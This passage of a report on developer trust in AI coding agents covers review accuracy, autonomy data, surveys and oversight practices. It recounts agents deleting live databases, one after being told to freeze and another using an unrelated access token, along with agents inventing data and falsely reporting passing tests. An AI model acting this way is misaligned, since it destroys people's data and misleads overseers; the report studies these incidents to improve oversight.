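The models accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort. Opus accepted 67 percent of them at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, though medium effort was about as good as high. Sonnet went from 65 to 49 percent and Haiku from 78 to 51. No model accepted fewer than 45 percent of the wrong changes at any setting.

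The reviewers rarely rejected correct changes, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9 percent) across all the models and settings. When they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the actual defect, though Shen and colleagues relied on other AI models to classify the comments.

An AI's rejection is therefore much more informative than its approval. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17 percent of agents' Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 55 percent of these, as Opus did at high effort, and rejects 9 percent of the good ones. The chance that a change is wrong then rises from 17 to about 56 percent after a rejection, but falls only to about 9 percent after an approval. That is a useful improvement for a review that costs about nine cents with Opus, but a developer would be unwise to leave billing code unread because the AI approved it.

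These figures may understate how well the AI reviewers did. The stricter tests came from the official fix, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked something the original problem report didn't require. Accepting such a change is arguably not a mistake. When Shen and colleagues excluded those 32, they could no longer show that higher effort helped any of the models, but the remaining 23 were too few to detect anything but a large effect.

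It is hard to say whether people would have done better, because nobody reviewed the same changes by hand. METR's maintainers reviewed other changes from the same benchmark and rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, but some of their objections were about style, which Shen and colleagues told the models to ignore. Django may also be an unusual test because its official fixes are public, and when Opus seemed to have memorized one, it was more likely to accept a wrong change. Memorized fixes would not be a problem with a company's private billing code, but the model would also have less information about how that code is meant to work.

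An AI reviewer can add to a person's review or replace it. Suppose the person alone would catch 60 percent of faulty changes and the AI alone would catch 55 percent. If they miss faulty changes independently, 18 percent get past both. But if the person sees the AI's approval, reads less carefully and catches 30 percent of the faulty changes that remain, about 32 percent get through. If the person approves whatever the AI has approved, 45 percent get through, which is more than the 40 percent the person would have missed alone.

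## How much freedom do developers give agents, and what has gone wrong?

A colleague who reviews the billing change sees only the finished code. While writing it, the agent may also have read a file of passwords, installed a package or altered a database, and the pull request might not show any of this. The developer decides how much the agent may do without asking her. She can approve each action, allow all actions in advance, or let the agent run while she watches.

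### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code's usage records to compare new users with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops for permission, in about 20 percent of their sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

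Anthropic thinks the rise in auto-approval more likely reflects a change in how people supervise agents than complacency. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas those who let the agent run have to stop it themselves. But complacency is possible, since people may tire of reading requests after hundreds of sessions without a disaster.

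The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, because people who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But a change in how users supervise the agent probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approval is on, and that auto-approved turns rise from 20 to 40 percent of all turns. For the overall rate to go from 5 to 9 percent, people would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with auto-approval on and only 1 percent with it off. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or be better at spotting trouble.

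Usage records also can't show which mistakes people missed. Interrupting 9 percent of turns could be excellent supervision if the agent goes wrong in 10 percent of them, but if it goes wrong in 30 percent, the user is missing most of the mistakes. And an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

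Few individuals may have changed their habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 15 of the first group and 20 of the second become heavy users, auto-approvers make up 43 percent of the heavy users, although nobody has changed their habits. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people finding the auto-approve setting. Recent versions start in auto mode, so the same measurement would mean something different today.

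Skill seems to matter as well as habit. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. One instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of that gap reflects the kind of work and other differences between users. After adjusting for these, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent more from the lowest level to the highest.

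Users who knew more also got better results. Firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, appeared in 15 percent of novice sessions and 28 to 33 percent of sessions at intermediate level or above. This suggests that some people are right to give an agent more to do. However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted users as more expert partly if they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. A session that went well for other reasons could therefore have made its user look more expert.

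### The seller's case for more autonomy

In its February study, Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and the growth was steady rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that users were gradually giving existing models autonomy the models could already handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

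The staff figures are the stronger evidence because they include results. Turns would also get steadily longer if users were growing steadily more complacent. Anthropic mentions Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but says it isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, partly because failing METR's tests has no real consequences. An agent may well be able to work through a long test migration alone and still need someone to check its work before it changes what customers pay.

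Anthropic earns more when people use Claude Code more, so it has an interest in finding that they are too cautious with it. It also argues against requiring people to approve every action, saying this would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. That conclusion suits the company but may still be correct. Willison, commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 study of permission prompts, also doubts that making people click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

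The least reassuring finding in the February study is that people were less involved in complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Long tasks are harder to check step by step, but they also give an agent more chances to go wrong.

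### What agent users say they check

Usage records don't show what people meant to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 agent users about the code they review and the actions they approve. They collected answers in August and September 2026 and discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, careless or otherwise unsuitable.

Of the 203 people, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action this way (61 percent compared with 67 percent). A developer could read every line of the billing change and still have let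 the agent open the file with the database password. Skipping the review can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless command, and Wu and colleagues don't treat every such approval as a mistake.

Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely run into more problems, but it is hard to argue from these figures that warnings alone make developers careful.

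Respondents also rated how much independence they gave an agent in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28 percent of the variation in these ratings, and average differences between activities for only 2 percent. Some of the remaining 70 percent may come from developers who distinguish between activities in opposite ways. If one trusts the agent with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, their differences cancel out in the average. The low figure for activities therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers generally lack functional specificity and apply one level of trust to everything. Two developers who differ in this way can't both be well calibrated, though, unless their agents or projects differ.

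Of the 175 developers who answered a question about what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66 percent mentioned reliability. 59 percent also wanted limits on what the agent could do, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. One would happily give an agent more autonomy if there were little chance of it causing "a large, silent failure".

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to report accepting code that later proved buggy (a correlation of −0.53). The 25 percent figure would be more worrying if it described reading before merging, because running code is one way to check it.

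### Does using an agent build trust?

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared 237 respondents' trust in AI tools with how long and how often they had used them. The correlation was 0.58, so use accounts for about a third of the variation in trust.

Part of that correlation is built into the questions. The trust score combines four statements, and agreement with two of them rises with use "almost by definition". These are that AI tools make the respondent more productive, which non-users can hardly claim, and that more experience makes the respondent willing to let the tools do more. But heavier users were also less likely to call the tools over-hyped and more likely to trust them above themselves on many tasks. Only 36 percent of agent users agreed that they trust the tools that much, and 47 percent disagreed. Worry about relying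 on AI too much was about the same at every level of use.

Ververs and colleagues suggest that developers learn to trust agents by using them. But they surveyed each person only once (a cross-sectional design), so they can't establish this. Suppose daily users average 70 on a 100-point trust scale and occasional users average 40. The results would be the same whether everyone started at 40 and daily use raised some people's trust, or the people who started at 70 took up daily use and the others didn't.

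A third factor, such as the kind of work a developer does, could also lead to both use and trust. A developer who spends her days on test migrations will see an agent succeed more often than one who maintains billing rules, so she has better reason to trust it and keep using it. People who were disappointed may also have stopped using agents, leaving the more trusting ones among the heavy users. Several of these explanations probably hold at once. To separate them, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly or, better, give agents to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' trust some months later.

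Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a similar pattern from its 2025 survey, in which 49 percent of daily AI users trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. Yet overall trust had fallen since the 2024 survey, which shows that a correlation between people can't predict how trust will change over time. Using AI may still build trust, since newcomers may have been more sceptical than earlier users.

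### Heavy use with limited trust

Many developers use AI without trusting it much. In the 2025 DORA survey, Google's study of software teams, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, and more than 80 percent thought it had made them more productive (Google Cloud, 2025). But only 24 percent trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30 percent trusted it little or not at all (Google, *How are developers using AI?*, 2025).

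Agents have since become much more common. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37 percent of respondents to an April survey used them at work daily, up from 14 percent in 2025. The company's main survey, published in October, found that 80 percent used some form of AI for at least an hour a day. It also asked how far they trusted the results. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers:

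| Trust in AI output at work | Percent |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0 |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3 |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3 |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3 |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6 |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5 |

Stack Overflow adds up the conditional and unconditional answers and reports that trust rose from 31 to 87 percent in a year. Much of that increase must come from the new answer options. The 2025 survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from trust to distrust, so someone who trusts AI only with low-risk work might have chosen distrust then, but counts as trusting now. Our World in Data also cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of developers. Calling developers' trust conditional is more accurate than calling it low or high.

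Developers can reasonably use agents heavily while trusting them only conditionally, provided that checking the work is quick. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, the developer does the job herself. If the agent's success rate is *p*, she spends 10 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is less than an hour whenever *p* exceeds one in six. She could therefore sensibly use an agent every day while expecting it to fail most of the time. This holds only if she can recognise a failure within those ten minutes, which is likely for a migration and much less likely for a billing rule.

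People seem to keep agents away from some of the riskiest work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those developing with AI used it to write code in familiar areas, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues found that practitioners turned to language models before documentation or colleagues but still verified the answers. Developers' use of AI may also have little to do with trust. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents thought AI was creating more work than it saved, but felt "very pressured to use it".

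### When agents could reach live data

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agent actions on its public API were irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. But at that rate, a session of 40 actions would have about a 27 percent chance of including at least one, although irreversible actions are surely concentrated in certain kinds of work. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 show how agents came to take destructive actions on systems that people depended on.

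In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent from Replit, an online coding service. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The app's development and live versions shared this database, so the agent had access to real records during ordinary work on the app. Lemkin had given his instruction only in the conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent told him that it couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones.

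Of the four cases, only Lemkin's shows much sign that an earlier success played a part. Days before the deletion, he had written with delight about how fast he was building and how addictive Replit was. That may explain why he kept going, but not why the agent had its access, which came with the product. By the time of the deletion, he had also caught the agent inventing data and had ordered the freeze, so he wasn't trusting it blindly.

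The second case involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services cost-tracking tool in part of China in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent fix a problem using their permissions, and its solution was to delete the environment and rebuild it. Nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and that any tool could have done the same damage. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, since a wrongly configured role gave the agent the power to delete the environment and the agent used it. The newspaper also reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, a target that could lead them to delegate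 work to agents whether or not earlier jobs had gone well.

Later that February, Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He let it run Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases to match a written description. To save a few dollars a month, Grigorev had put the site in the same set-up as DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses, against the agent's advice. While removing some duplicates, the agent loaded an old record that included the course platform, then used Terraform to destroy everything the record listed. This deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Grigorev had not switched on protection against deletion. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about a day later. He now reviews Terraform's plans and runs any destructive commands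 himself.

Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much. But he combined the two sites to save money, and the trust he describes could have come from many uneventful sessions as easily as from one impressive success.

In April 2026, Jer Crane described how an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, the car rental software company he founded. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not realise that it could also delete data. Railway required no confirmation for the deletion and kept the volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest separate backup was three months old, but Railway managed to recover the data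 within days. Nobody had decided to trust the agent with the live database, so its earlier successes can't explain why it had access.

Watching the agent and stepping in would have done little to prevent a deletion that took nine seconds. This weakens Anthropic's argument that people can supervise agents by interrupting them, at least for actions that take effect at once. Grigorev and Crane also couldn't have counted on recovering their data. Both got it back because a provider could restore what they couldn't.

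These cases are good evidence that an agent with enough access can do serious damage while carrying out an ordinary task. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended well, and owners are more likely to publicise a deleted database than an uneventful session. They are even weaker evidence that memorable successes lead developers to grant too much access, because a default setting, a misconfigured role, a wish to save money and a forgotten token are enough to explain the access.

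Anthropic's usage records could better test whether memorable successes lead users to loosen control. If they do, users should turn on auto-approval more often in the days after an agent finishes an unusually large task than after an equally long run of routine sessions. The February study grouped people by number of sessions and didn't report what had happened just before they changed the setting.

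## Which working practices bring trust into line with performance?

A developer could better decide what to delegate if she knew how often the agent succeeds at each kind of work and how many of its mistakes she misses. Several working practices can supply those figures, and others limit the damage when she doesn't have them. Researchers have tried a few of these practices on developers and others mainly on students in simulated control rooms. The rest are still supported mostly by argument.

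### Forecast each job, then score the forecast

Before each run, the developer writes down the probability that the agent will succeed. Afterwards she can grade her forecasts with the Brier score, which counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0 and averages the squared differences between forecasts and results. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent will score 0.25.

Suppose a developer forecasts a 90 percent chance of success for each of ten jobs, and the agent succeeds at six. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, so her average score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by forecasting 50 percent every time. Forecasts of 60 percent would have added 0.16 for each success and 0.36 for each failure, giving a score of 0.24.

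Forecasting 60 percent for every job would correct her overtrust on average, but her forecasts would have poor resolution because they wouldn't separate likely successes from likely failures. If five of the jobs were migrations that all succeeded, and five were billing changes of which one succeeded, forecasts of 90 percent for migrations and 20 percent for billing changes would have scored 0.085. She gains more by distinguishing the two kinds of job than by lowering all her forecasts.

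Scoring people's forecasts doesn't reliably make them better forecasters. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen had five student developers estimate how long small programming tasks would take and how likely each estimate was to be within 10 percent of the actual time. They learned the result after every task. On the first five tasks, they gave an average probability of 50 percent and were right 16 percent of the time. On the last five, the figures were 43 and 8 percent. Across this study and another with ten professionals, most developers stayed overconfident.

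The students who improved tended to use an explicit method, such as checking how often their earlier estimates had been right, instead of going by feel. Evidence from five students is only suggestive, but the method is sensible. The developer could start from the agent's past success rate on that kind of job and depart from it only for a reason she can write down.

Larger studies outside programming are also discouraging. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave people scored feedback on their confidence about which of two urban areas had more inhabitants. The feedback did not improve their calibration in either of two experiments, which had 610 and 871 participants. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a course of three to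 four hours on 70 analysts. The course reduced their overconfidence when they estimated ranges, but it also made them more cautious on true-or-false questions, where they were already too cautious. It seems to have lowered their confidence without improving their sense of when they were right.

Still, Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which feedback did help, and note that weather forecasters, who find out quickly whether they were right, are very well calibrated. A developer's jobs also recur, unlike questions about city populations. The main benefit of forecasting may be the record it leaves, which she can consult even if her intuition never improves.

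The record is useful only if something other than her own impression determines what counts as a success. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI and then revised their answers. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted an always-right assistant 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. The developer should therefore score a billing forecast only after someone has compared real invoices with the contract.

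Feedback can also change what people say they believe about an AI without changing how much they rely on it, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). To guard against this, the developer could decide in advance how she will act on each forecast, for instance by reading every line of any change she rates below 90 percent.

Agents' forecasts of their own success are often far too high, so developers shouldn't simply adopt them. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs, so developers who still want a forecast could use that kind of prompt.

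### Test the agent on old jobs

A team can learn more from a weekend of testing an agent on a private task set than from months of forecasts. The team picks finished jobs from its own repository, restores the code to its state before each job and gives the agent the original request. It withholds the tests and the later history so the agent can't copy the answer. It also sorts the jobs into task classes and runs each job several times because, in Jarmak's words, "one run is one draw".

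This addresses the developer's original mistake. With results from twenty past migrations and twenty past billing changes, she would have a separate success rate for each and would not need to guess how well one predicts the other.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method for turning records of real coding sessions into tests. Most of the effort goes into rebuilding the old software environments, and the paper compares three ways to do this.

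| Replay score | Hard cases | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt to build it | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With an agent that starts and repairs it | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Full method, which also infers missing dependencies | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A single attempt at the build almost never worked, but an agent that could repair the build was able to handle the easy cases. A team with a simple project may therefore be able to build its task set with little effort.

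In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) offer a cheaper alternative that predicts an agent's chance of success from features of the task, such as the problem statement and the state of the repository, without running the agent. They developed it for public benchmarks, so a team would need to check it against some of its own results. Their work also suggests the software around a model substantially affects its measured performance. Teams should therefore test an agent with the same tools and settings their developers use.

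Researchers routinely test agents on past tasks, but their studies don't address whether developers who see the results trust the agent more accurately. A set of past tasks is no longer a useful test if the team keeps adjusting its instructions until the agent passes, so it makes sense to hold some tasks back.

### Leave some jobs to chance

A team can measure how much time an agent saves by running a small version of METR's trials, as Shore (2026) explains in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*. The developer estimates how long a task will take before a random draw decides whether she may use AI, because knowing the result would change her estimate. Over the same weeks, the team mixes tasks that allow AI with tasks that forbid it, so that other improvements, such as clearer requests, affect both equally.

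Shore then compares each person's or team's ratio of actual to estimated time with and without the agent. If tasks typically take 2 times the estimate without the agent and 1.6 times with it, the agent makes the team 1.25 times as fast. The comparison works even if the estimates are far too optimistic, as long as they are equally optimistic for tasks done with and without the agent.

Shore's graphs combine real task times from a video game with a simulated AI effect, so they illustrate the method but don't test it. METR tested it on developers, but its second trial had problems because people withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. A team might have less of this problem if it compared two agents, or an expensive set-up with a cheap one, as Shore also suggests.

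Shore stresses that speed is only part of the answer. The team should also count the faults found in each group of tasks over the next month or two. Otherwise, an agent that finishes early but leaves faults to fix later will look better than it is.

### Let people see the agent fail

Experiments on automated aids suggest that people check a machine more carefully after they have seen it go wrong. In studies at the Berlin Institute of Technology, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against the instruments.

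*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises an early experiment in which a diagnostic aid gave some students false diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might fail. The students who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more carefully for faults it failed to report.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse with 24 students. During training, half of them saw the aid miss two faults out of ten. In the test, 18 percent of this group failed to notice the aid's first miss, compared with 80 percent of those who had only received a warning. The two groups did about equally well on the second miss, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first. But when the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference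 between the groups.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students false diagnoses from an automated aid. Of the students who had already seen a false diagnosis, 4.5 percent followed the next false one, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had not seen one before. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no clear difference. Trust ratings fell sharply after a failure and recovered slowly, so exposing people to failures can also make them trust an aid somewhat too little.

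Seeing a failure doesn't stop everyone from trusting automation too much. Five of the eleven students who followed a false diagnosis in this experiment had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, and four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the Berlin results, in which training reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

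A team could hold a short training session that shows new users failures from its private task set, including a hard-coded answer, a false report of passing tests and tidy code that breaks a pricing rule. The Berlin studies suggest that showing only one of these would leave people unprepared for the others. The trainer should also say how often each failure occurs, or the session may replace one misleading memory with another. None of these experiments involved code, so how much developers would benefit is a guess.

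### Plant faults in review

Real faults may be too rare to show how well a reviewer detects them. Jarmak makes this point about automated graders with an example in which 20 of 1,000 items contain defects. A sample of 100 would include about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A team can get more data by planting faults. Someone adds a realistic fault to an agent's finished change and sends it through ordinary review, with merging blocked. The reviewer learns what the planted fault was right after the review. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60 percent, and find 9 real faults in the same period. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 15 real faults, and about 6 got through.

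The weak point is the assumption that reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones. If they catch only 30 percent of real faults, the 9 they found imply a total of 30, of which they missed 21. Planted faults should therefore resemble the agent's actual failures, especially those that reviewers can spot only if they know a business rule. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment found such faults much harder to spot than misplaced digits. Even with realistic faults, planting 20 would leave the detection rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

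Researchers, including Tufano and colleagues, have used planted faults to measure professional code reviewers, so the measurement is feasible. Those experiments don't show whether planting faults regularly improves a team's reviews. It might, since the occasional fault gives reviewers a reason to keep reading, much like the failures in the Berlin studies. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, and managers shouldn't use the results to rank them. Otherwise reviewers will probably spend their effort looking for the planted faults.

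### Widen permissions one kind of work at a time

Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action. For dependency upgrades, the agent might begin by proposing changes, then open pull requests, and finally merge its own work when the tests pass. A good record on upgrades doesn't extend its authority in billing. Jarmak also recommends a fixed set of actions that need a person's approval no matter how much authority the agent has gained.

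Limits on an agent have to work even if it ignores its instructions. A warning in a prompt leaves the agent able to do what the warning forbids, and a review that records a rejection without blocking the change is only advisory. If Replit's agent had lacked the credentials for Jason Lemkin's live database, it could not have changed the database, whether or not it obeyed him.

Staged permissions can also correct undertrust, but only if the team decides in advance what an agent must do to reach the next step. Thirty checked successes in a row might be enough to let an agent merge routine upgrades, but they wouldn't be enough for billing changes, because the failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent. Without such a rule, a cautious team may leave its agent at the first step for years.

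The thresholds in this proposal are matters of judgement, and Jarmak describes the suggested starting values for new systems as personal defaults, not measured effects. But a team needn't wait for a trial before taking the live database password away from an agent that doesn't need it.

When the model changes, the team should rerun its private task set before giving the new version the old one's permissions. It can also keep part of the old record. Suppose the previous model got 40 of 50 upgrades right and the team counts each old result as a fifth of a new one, so the old record counts as 8 out of 10. If the new model then gets 10 out of 10, the combined rate is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Counting every old result in full would give 83 percent, and ignoring them all would give an implausible 100 percent. The one-fifth weight is a guess, but a large improvement on the task set would justify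 a smaller weight.

### Small changes, with evidence and an owner

A reviewer can check a change more easily if it does one thing. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh, those who split complex tasks into smaller requests were less likely to accept an answer just because the AI presented it confidently (a correlation of −0.40). These are self-reports, and careful developers may tend both to split tasks and to question confident answers. A limit on the size of a change should cover the number of decisions in it as well as the number of lines.

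Requiring evidence would change what many programmers do. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who program, most of them at American universities, to describe one task they had done with AI and how they had checked the result. The table shows how often each check appeared in the 506 usable accounts.

| Check | Percent of accounts |
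|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8 |
| Inspected its output | 22.5 |
| Read the code | 19.4 |
| Inspected a graph | 16.2 |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5 |
| Used automated tests | 2.8 |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0 |

Some people probably did more checking than they wrote down. The accounts also date from the summer of 2025, and most concerned ChatGPT rather than agents, which can write and run their own tests. Light checking is sometimes enough. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether the lines are thicker. But 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging mentioned only running the code, which is more worrying because an error message can disappear without anyone having fixed its cause.

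The scientists' confidence in their checking had no clear relationship to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. So a reviewer who says "I'm confident in this change" has told the team very little, and they should ask what the reviewer did to check it.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay between the user and the AI from those that use something independent, such as a hand calculation or an earlier program. Independent checks can take little effort. For example, one scientist made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. A team could require one independent check for every change that affects money.

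Each change should also have one named owner. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reviews flight-simulator experiments in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Crews were as prone to this bias as people working alone. This suggests that adding a second reviewer may help less than making the first one accountable, although code reviewers, unlike cockpit crews, can work separately. The owner also needs enough time to check the change and the authority to reject it, or naming them will only establish whom to blame.

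### When checking takes more than it saves

Developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said that checking took up much of the time AI had saved them. Nearly all of them (99.1 percent) had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to have a subtle bug, but few programmers could say that their own code had never had one. The aim should be to check until more checking is no longer worth the effort.

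Suppose 5 percent of the agent's billing changes contain a fault that takes 20 hours to fix, and a 15-minute check catches 60 percent of them. On average the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,200 minutes, or 36 minutes, so it is worthwhile. If 2 percent of dependency upgrades contain a fault that takes an hour to fix, the same check saves less than a minute, and the developer should skip it. If checking a change properly would take her at least as long as writing it, she should write it herself or get the agent to produce something easier to check.

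The practices also require some work regardless of a team's size. A team of three with one small product may never recover the days it spends building a task set, and it could reasonably settle for forecasts, limited permissions and small changes. A company with hundreds of developers and an agent in every repository has much less reason to skip the task set.

A stronger objection is that the model will have changed by the time a team has a good record. This is a serious problem for forecasts that are collected slowly, since success rates at OpenAI doubled in seven months. A private task set avoids most of the problem, because most of the work is in building the set, and the team can rerun it on every new model. Planted faults test the reviewers, whose habits probably change more slowly than the models do. A developer who keeps no record has the same problem, because her memory of the migration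 goes out of date just as fast.

### The billing change again

Suppose the developer's company had adopted these practices before she asked for the change. Its task set includes twelve past billing jobs, and the current agent has attempted each three times. It passed eight of them every time, two only sometimes and two never. The two it never passed both involved a rule that appears only in customers' contracts. The new request also depends on a contract, so she forecasts a 60 percent chance of success, although the same agent passes 95 percent of the migrations.

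The developer still uses the agent, because a correct first draft would save her a day. She adds the contract's wording to the request and splits the job into the calculation, the refunds and the invoice text. The agent works without access to live accounts. Someone in finance works out five bills by hand, including one for a 31-day month, and doesn't show them to the agent. The developer puts her name on the change, runs the new code on copies of last month's accounts, and looks at every bill that differs from the one the company sent.

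Four of the five bills match. The fifth is wrong because the agent counted the day of the switch under the old plan, but the contract puts it under the new one. She has the agent correct the rule, checks a few more cases and merges the change. Her forecast was about whether the agent would succeed unaided, so she records a failure and a Brier score of 0.36. She still gives the next migration only a quick look.

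## Which interface designs reduce overtrust?

Company practices depend on people keeping them up. Tool makers can build some of the same help into the agent's interface, where it also reaches developers who have never thought about calibration.

Some designs are meant to improve developers' judgement of the agent, for example by showing them where the code may be wrong. Others limit the damage when developers misjudge it. Most of the experiments have tested the first kind, with mixed results.

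### Highlighting doubtful code

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, it writes, and a tool can highlight the least probable ones. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 30 programmers at a large technology company (*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023). Each programmer had up to ten minutes to fix each of three short AI-written programs. One program had no highlights, one had improbable tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on the tokens that other programmers had most often changed when fixing it.

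| Average per program | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens didn't help. A token can be improbable just because the model had many good options, as when it names a new variable. People worked faster when the highlights marked code likely to be edited than when they marked improbable tokens, but it's less certain that they worked faster than with no highlights, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The likely-edit highlights also had the advantage of coming from people who had already fixed the same programs. A tool that highlights new code would have to predict those edits.

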